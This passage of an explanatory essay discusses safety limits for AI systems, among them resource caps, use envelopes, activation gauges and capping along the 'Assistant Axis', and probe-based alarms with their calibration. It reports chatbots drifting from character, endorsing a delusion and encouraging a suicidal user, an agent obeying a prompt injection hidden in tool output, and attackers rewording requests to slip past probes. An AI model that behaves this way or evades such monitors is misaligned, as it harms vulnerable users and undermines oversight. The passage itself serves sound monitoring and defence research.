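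Suppose the same system answers the parent of a toddler with the sentence about two paracetamol tablets every six hours. A model with 200 billion parameters needs roughly 8 trillion operations to produce those 20 or so tokens, which takes one chip less than a hundredth of a second at full speed. A cap on computation low enough to prevent this sentence would prevent every other sentence too. Electricity limits fail for the same reason. Limits on location and time also fail, because the sentence is just as dangerous when it comes from a permitted data centre during permitted hours.

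Even when a harm requires a lot of a resource, the amount required can fall. If the owner of the file chose a common password, or used the same one on a website that has leaked it, the agent might need only a few guesses. The cap would still work as designed, as the stall protection did at Roselawn, but it would no longer be below the failure threshold. An agent can also avoid a cap if it can rent computers that the cap doesn't cover, and chips already in use without location or time limits will keep working without them.

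Resource limits therefore work best against harms that inherently require a lot of physical resources, such as a violent movement or an enormous search. Many of the harms in the previous two sections need hardly any resources per person. For example, a modest computer could give directions to all ten thousand drivers who block a side street.

### Limits on what people use it for

The remaining option is to restrict the situations in which people use an AI system. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies to classify the claims that appear in safety cases. One type, the envelope-constrained claim, describes envelope protection. It states that a system is safe as long as it operates within validated limits, and that it will move to a safe state if it goes outside them, for example by halting, continuing with reduced functions or handing over to a person.

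The hospital dosing assistant from the discussion of semantic harm could support such a claim. Its envelope might cover only adult patients with complete records and listed drugs with established maximum doses. If any entry is missing or the proposed dose exceeds the maximum, the software blocks the recommendation and calls a pharmacist. All four conditions then hold for the overdose hazard, provided the records are correct.

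Whether the claim can work depends on how the software recognises the edge of the envelope. Some boundaries are easy to check. Lee and colleagues give the example of a system that is safe when authorised employees use it with text from internal sources. A computer can verify a login, a file type and a source. They also describe systems that can use only approved tools or cannot connect to the internet. A boundary such as "questions about medicine doses" is harder to check, because the software has to interpret a question to decide whether it falls inside. A nurse might ask whether a patient can have a glass of wine tonight, and the answer could depend on the paracetamol the patient is taking.

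The envelope can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Many organisations build their applications on another company's model, which that company can change without telling them. Lee and colleagues contrast this with aircraft software, which stays fixed after certification. No more than about a tenth of the studies they reviewed linked safety claims to monitoring of the system in use, so most of the safety cases would have had no way to detect such a change.

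Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, goes further and calls safe general-purpose AI "an oxymoron". His argument comes from system safety, the branch of engineering associated with Nancy Leveson, which treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who use it, their instructions and their surroundings. A model on its own can be reliable, but it cannot be safe or unsafe. Aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, for example, but flying remains safe because pilots get new measurements and know how to respond. Facial recognition can work perfectly and still do great harm if someone uses it to persecute a minority. So nobody can make a claim about safety without first saying where and how people will use the system.

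Dobbe also points to what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. The strength of materials limits what engineers can build, but almost nothing stops a programmer from adding another function, so software can become too complex for anyone to understand. For many safety-critical uses, Dobbe recommends simpler, purpose-built models or other solutions instead of general-purpose AI.

The argument shows that nobody can certify a general-purpose model once for every use, not that every use is unsafe. Dobbe's recommendation applies only to safety-critical settings. Mains electricity is also general-purpose. Nobody could guarantee that it is safe for whatever people might plug in, so a circuit breaker limits the current to the whole house and each appliance has its own protection. A general model inside the kind of narrow application Ammann hopes to build would be protected in a similar way.

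Giving up generality has drawbacks that would not appear in a safety case for the narrow system. A purpose-built dosing program may fail to interpret symptoms that a worried patient describes in everyday language, or to detect that a question about tablets is really about depression. A set of narrow tools can also leave gaps where problems cross fields. Giving up generality would also rule out open-ended agents such as Byrnes's imaginary company founder.

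People also use general chatbots for critical questions whether or not anyone has approved that use. If a developer blocks all medical questions, some users will ask a doctor, but others will turn to a less careful chatbot or go without advice. A hospital assistant that reaches the edge of its envelope can call a pharmacist. Someone alone at home with chest pain may have nobody to take over, so a public chatbot would at least have to recognise the emergency from what they write and tell them to call an ambulance.

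## Limits on readings taken inside the model

Compute thresholds, test scores and limits on use don't require measurements inside the model, but whoever runs a model can take such measurements. While a language model processes text, it computes activations, the internal numbers that determine its next word. Researchers have begun to monitor activations and set limits on the readings. Such a limit is a form of intrinsic control and can act on every word of a conversation.

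### How to build a gauge from activations

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of several thousand numbers for each token. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, but many properties of the text, or of the model's behaviour, correspond at least roughly to a direction in the space of all such lists.

To find a direction, researchers run the model many times under two conditions, such as answering normally and playing a character. They average the activations for each condition and subtract one average from the other. If *a* and *b* are the two averages, the direction is

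*v* = (*a* − *b*) / |*a* − *b*|

where the division makes *v* one unit long. The reading for a new activation *h* is its projection onto *v*, written ⟨*h*, *v*⟩. To calculate it, they multiply each number in *h* by the matching number in *v* and add up the results.

Suppose each list had only two numbers. If the average is (6, 3) for normal answers and (2, 0) for role-play, the difference is (4, 3), its length is 5, and *v* is (0.8, 0.6). The average reading is then 6.6 for normal answers and 1.6 for role-play. A new activation of (1, 2) has a reading of 2.0, so by this gauge the model is close to playing a character.

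These gauges easily meet the condition of timely measurement because the model computes the activations anyway. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, recorded activations in a 7-billion-parameter model and detected no delay when the model handled one request at a time.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built a gauge of this kind for a chatbot's character. A model first learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and developers then train it to play the Assistant, a helpful and harmless character. They studied three models that anyone can download, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

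The researchers had each model play 275 roles, from editor and consultant to pirate and ghost. For each role, they combined five sets of instructions with 240 questions, producing 1,200 answers. Another AI model rated how fully each answer expressed the role, and the researchers averaged the activations from the answers that scored high enough.

They then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. Four directions accounted for 70 percent of the variance among roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These are few directions, given that each activation is a list of several thousand numbers, but they describe only how roles differ from each other. In a sample of ordinary chats, the role directions accounted for between 19 and 34 percent of the variance in activations. The rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the answers.

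In all three models, the most important direction ran from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to professional roles, such as consultant and reviewer. The default Assistant was almost at the professional end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's average activation minus that of the fully played roles. The later study *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction but treats it only as a measurement scale, because other directions might serve as well.

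Adding a multiple of the Assistant direction to a model's activations changes its behaviour, whereas moving the needle of a pressure gauge does not change the pressure in the tank. When pushed away from the Assistant while acting as a debugger, Qwen introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. When pushed towards the Assistant, the models gave fewer harmful answers to adversarial prompts. These results are evidence that the direction plays some part in causing the behaviour.

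The researchers also used the gauge to follow 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four kinds of topic, with other AI models playing the users. The readings stayed in the Assistant's usual range in coding and writing conversations, but fell much lower in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This happened with all three models and with all three of the AI models that played users.

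The reading seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written. Lu and colleagues could predict 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the next reading from the latest message alone, but only about 10 percent of the variance in how much the reading changed from the previous one. A low reading may therefore partly reflect the subject of the conversation. If someone describes a painful experience, the reading may drop whether the model's answer is good or bad.

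Some of the answers were clearly bad. A simulated user who believed they had awakened Qwen's consciousness mentioned that their family was worried, and Qwen assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality. Llama encouraged another simulated user who hinted at suicide. In both conversations, the readings had fallen well below the Assistant's usual range.

Fifteen turns is a short session for a programming agent. *ContextEcho* (2026), a test of 23 models from ten organisations, found that some drift substantially from their usual character during long coding sessions, mainly in their tone and how they describe themselves. Some began to drift almost immediately, others after dozens of steps, and one hardly changed. Models therefore stay in character less reliably while coding than the shorter conversations suggest.

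### Activation capping

To stop the drift, Lu and colleagues set a limit on the reading and enforced it while the model was computing its answer. They call this activation capping, although the cap is a minimum. If *τ* is the cap, the rule replaces each activation *h* as follows:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

The earlier two-number activation, (1, 2), has a reading of 2. With a cap of 5, the reading minus the cap is −3. This is below 0, so the rule subtracts −3*v*, which is the same as adding 3*v*, or (2.4, 1.8). The new activation is (3.4, 3.8), and its reading is 5. If the reading had been 7, the minimum would have been 0 and the rule would have changed nothing. The rule also leaves unchanged the part of the activation at right angles to *v*, which should contain most of the content of the model's answer.

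Capping resembles the way Airbus computers hold the angle of attack just below the stall while the pilot keeps flying. The conversation continues, and nobody has to stop the model or take over. The researchers had to cap eight of Qwen's 64 layers at once, and 16 of Llama's 80.

They tested the cap on those two models with 1,100 adversarial prompts. It reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60 percent, though a summary from Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, puts the reduction at roughly 50 percent. With the cap on, the models did no worse overall on four tests covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations with the cap on, Qwen no longer endorsed the user's delusion, and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress.

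The improvement is large, but many harmful answers remain. Without a cap, adversarial prompts of this kind succeeded between 65 and 89 percent of the time on the three models, so a 60 percent reduction would still leave between 26 and 35 percent succeeding. The researchers also chose the best settings using these same tests, which tends to overstate how well those settings work. None of the ability tests covered fiction or role-play, where keeping a model in character as the Assistant is most likely to make it less useful. Requests for a particular author's voice were among the messages that lowered the reading.

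### Does the cap mark a danger?

The cap is the 25th percentile of the readings from about 912,000 earlier answers, most of which the models gave while playing a role or showing a particular trait. Lu and colleagues also tried the 1st, 50th and 75th percentiles, and chose the 25th because it best balanced preventing harm and preserving ability. The cap is a policy limit, since nobody has found a reading at which a model becomes dangerous. If the researchers had included more roles like pirate and fewer like analyst, the 25th percentile would have been lower for the same models.

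The cap is also close to normal operation. Both the cap and the default Assistant's average reading are at about the 25th percentile, so many ordinary answers presumably fall below the cap and get adjusted. A compressor's relief valve set this way would keep opening during everyday use, which would be a serious fault. Here it may matter little if the adjustments are small and harmless, as the ability tests suggest.

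To test how well the reading tracks harm, Lu and colleagues had Qwen and the other models begin 2,750 conversations in various roles. They then continued each one with 440 harmful requests and compared the share of harmful answers with the reading from the first turn. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, which when squared means the reading accounts for about 15 to 27 percent of the variation in the share of harmful answers.

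A reading of a model's distance from the Assistant is not enough to determine the hazard. The angel and demon roles lie at about the same distance, but the models gave harmful answers more often as the demon.

Envelope protection, however, needs only a region that is reliably safe, and the evidence for that is better. In this experiment, models very rarely gave harmful answers when their readings were near the Assistant end. A cap that keeps readings there would block the angel persona as well as the demon, but that is acceptable if nobody needs the angel.

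The safe region covers only the hazard tested in the experiment, a model helping with a harmful request. The paracetamol sentence would probably get a high reading even if the patient were a toddler, because a gauge of character can't detect an honest mistake.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their three models were not among the most capable, and none reasoned at length before answering, as many newer models do. Their simulated users may not behave like real ones. The Assistant's character may also not correspond to a straight line in activation space, in which case a single projection would miss part of it.

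### One gauge in 31 languages

The original cap was based on English conversations. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the measurement on Qwen in 31 languages, using translations of 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. It compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

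The similarity to the English direction averaged 0.74, ranging from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Chance differences between runs explain little of this, since two separate measurements had a similarity of 0.97 in English and 0.89 in Swahili.

A low similarity makes the English gauge less sensitive. If *w* is the Swahili direction, a shift of 10 units along it changes the English reading by

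10 × ⟨*w*, *v*⟩ = 10 × 0.38 = 3.8 units.

A Swahili conversation could therefore move a long way from its own version of the Assistant while the English reading changed much less.

The cap was also in the wrong place for other languages. Yoo and colleagues compared Qwen's default state, its average activation when it answers without being asked to play a character, with the cap Lu and colleagues had calibrated. The default state was above the cap in English but below it in all 30 other languages, so the rule would shift the model's ordinary behaviour in those languages.

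The gap tended to be larger for languages rarer on the web. This could mean that the model really is less firmly in character in those languages, which would fit earlier evidence that chatbots are easier to misuse in them. Yoo and colleagues also found that the activations behind harmful answers were closer to the default state in the rarer languages, which suggests a smaller margin. The average distance was 0.057 of the typical activation length, compared with 0.080 in common languages. But they could compare only three rare languages with two common ones, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

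Yoo and colleagues did not test the cap itself in other languages, so nobody knows whether the extra pushing would do harm or good. They also relied on machine translation and AI judges, and made the comparison with the cap only in Qwen. Their results are still a good reason to calibrate each language separately, as they recommend. Airbus's designers could calibrate for each flap setting because they had a complete list of the settings. But chatbot users switch languages mid-sentence, and language is only one of the conditions that might shift the reading.

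### From a score to an alarm

A developer can use activations to raise an alarm instead of adjusting them. A probe is a small program that learns from labelled examples to turn a model's activations into a danger score. Someone then has to choose the score at which to stop the model or call a person.

Researchers usually judge a probe by its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with a tie counting as half:

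AUROC = P(*S*<sub>unsafe</sub> > *S*<sub>safe</sub>) + ½ P(*S*<sub>unsafe</sub> = *S*<sub>safe</sub>)

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases, independent of any particular threshold. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for random guessing.

A probe can rank unsafe cases above most safe ones and still be useless as an alarm. Suppose that out of 100 safe cases, eight score higher than every unsafe case and the other 92 score lower than every unsafe case. The AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold low enough to catch an unsafe case also produces at least eight false alarms. An operator who can accept only five must set the threshold higher, where the probe catches no unsafe cases.

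Gao found something similar in an experiment with an AI agent that used software tools. One tool's output contained a hidden instruction from an attacker, and Gao ran each case ten times because the agent obeyed inconsistently. A probe read the agent's activations just after it had received the instruction and predicted whether it would obey. One version, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to allow 5 percent false alarms, it flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent had obeyed at least once.

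The two figures are not quite comparable, because the AUROC counts each attempt separately, whereas the 38 cases group ten attempts together. Gao grouped them because an operator has to deal with false alarms task by task. If each check of a safe task has a probability *p* of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

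If each check has a 5 percent false alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 40 percent. With 20 checks it is 64 percent. In practice the checks are seldom independent. If they always agreed, the rate would stay at 5 percent, and if their false alarms never coincided, ten checks would bring it to 50 percent. Calculating the rate for a whole task therefore requires knowing how the checks are related, as well as the rate for a single check.

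The remedy is to calibrate the alarm on whole tasks. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an answer at every step and raises an alarm the first time the answer's safety score falls below a fixed threshold. The threshold is set to control the risk for the entire answer.

### Why 59 safe cases are the minimum

To limit false alarms to 5 percent, an operator needs a threshold that at most 5 percent of safe cases will exceed. The most cautious choice is the highest score among the safe cases already on record. This threshold is high enough only if the record includes at least one of the highest-scoring 5 percent of all safe cases. If it does, at most 5 percent of future safe cases will score higher.

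Each independent safe case has a 95 percent chance of falling outside the top 5 percent, so the chance that all *m* of them do is 0.95<sup>*m*</sup>. For 95 percent confidence in the threshold, this must be no more than 0.05:

*m* ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The operator therefore needs at least 59 safe cases. Ten attempts at one task do not count as ten cases, because they are not independent. A stricter limit on false alarms requires more cases: 299 for a rate of 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. Even at 0.1 percent, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would produce up to 100,000 false alarms a day.

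Having enough cases guarantees a limit on false alarms, but not that the probe will catch anything. The guarantee also lapses if future cases differ from those on record. In Gao's experiment with the tool-using agent, another version of the probe had a threshold certified to keep false alarms below 10 percent, but it produced them in 14 of 75 cases, or 19 percent. If the new cases had resembled the old ones, a rate that high would have had a probability of about 0.2 percent. Changing the model can also spoil a probe. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that fine-tuning often did so, although recalibration without new labels repaired the damage.

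### Monitors that did better

Gao tested monitors for four purposes. The first two in the table combine activations with an analysis of the text, and the others use activations alone. False alarms are in brackets.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught at the 5% setting | Caught at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.96 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.93 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
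| Whether an agent will obey a hidden instruction, from average activations | 0.92 per attempt | 0% (0%) | 11% (0%) |
| The same, from activations at the last token | 0.80 per case | 5% (0%) | 53% (19%) |
| Whether an agent using a web browser will fail its task | 0.87 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

The monitors in the first two rows are useful. At the 5 percent setting, adding activations to the text analysis raised the share of high-stakes requests caught from 38 to 64 percent, and the share of refusals predicted from 61 to 72 percent. They still fell short of Gao's standard of catching 80 percent at both settings. For the browser agent, Gao had only 23 independent safe cases, too few to certify either limit. That monitor therefore raised no alarms, and Gao rightly did not count its lack of false alarms as a success.

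In a further test on refusals, Gao trained a probe to work well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.92, but it caught more refusals with fewer false alarms at the 10 percent setting, so a developer who chose between the original and new probes by AUROC would have picked the worse one for that setting.

Gao does not argue that activation monitors fail in general. The study of the tool-using agent covered one small model and one kind of attack, and its 38 unsafe cases fell short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. Its results also depend on grouping ten attempts together, which may not match how people use such an agent. Gao analysed the two more successful monitors after seeing earlier results on the same data, which weakens the evidence for them.

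There is also a ceiling on what activations can add. A model computes them from the text it receives, so they contain no information that is not already in that text. In Gao's notation, if *Y* is the outcome, *O* everything the model has received and *A* the activations, then

*I*(*Y*; *A* | *O*) = 0.

A model's activations help in practice because they can make information in the text much easier for a small program to use, but they cannot supply facts about the user that the text leaves out.

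### Probes in Gemini

Google has put probes into its chatbot Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. The researchers chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates on test requests, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. These weights reflect how much Google is willing to inconvenience its users, so the resulting threshold is another policy limit.

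The length of a request turned out to matter a great deal. A simple probe averages its scores over all the tokens, so a harmful request of 100 tokens that score 10 each almost disappears among 900,000 tokens that score 0. The average is about 0.001. Taking the highest scores instead avoids this, but gives a long harmless text more chances to set off the alarm. The probes in this table also differed in other ways, but the pattern is clear:

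| How the probe combines scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on short ordinary requests | False alarms on long ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 14% | 99% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 10% | 0% | 1.1% | 82% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 9% | 3% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

Tests on short requests alone would have made the first two probes look almost equally good. Kramár and colleagues selected the third for further work and combined it with a larger model. The probe lets low-scoring requests through and flags high-scoring ones, and the larger model judges those in between, about 8 percent of the total. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the difference was within the range of uncertainty.

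The exact threshold matters less when a borderline score leads to a closer look and not to a refusal. Deliberate evasion is still a problem. The selected probe missed 42 percent of harmful requests that another AI model had disguised. Unlike the air pressure on a relief valve, an attacker can adapt, rewording a request until its score falls below the threshold.
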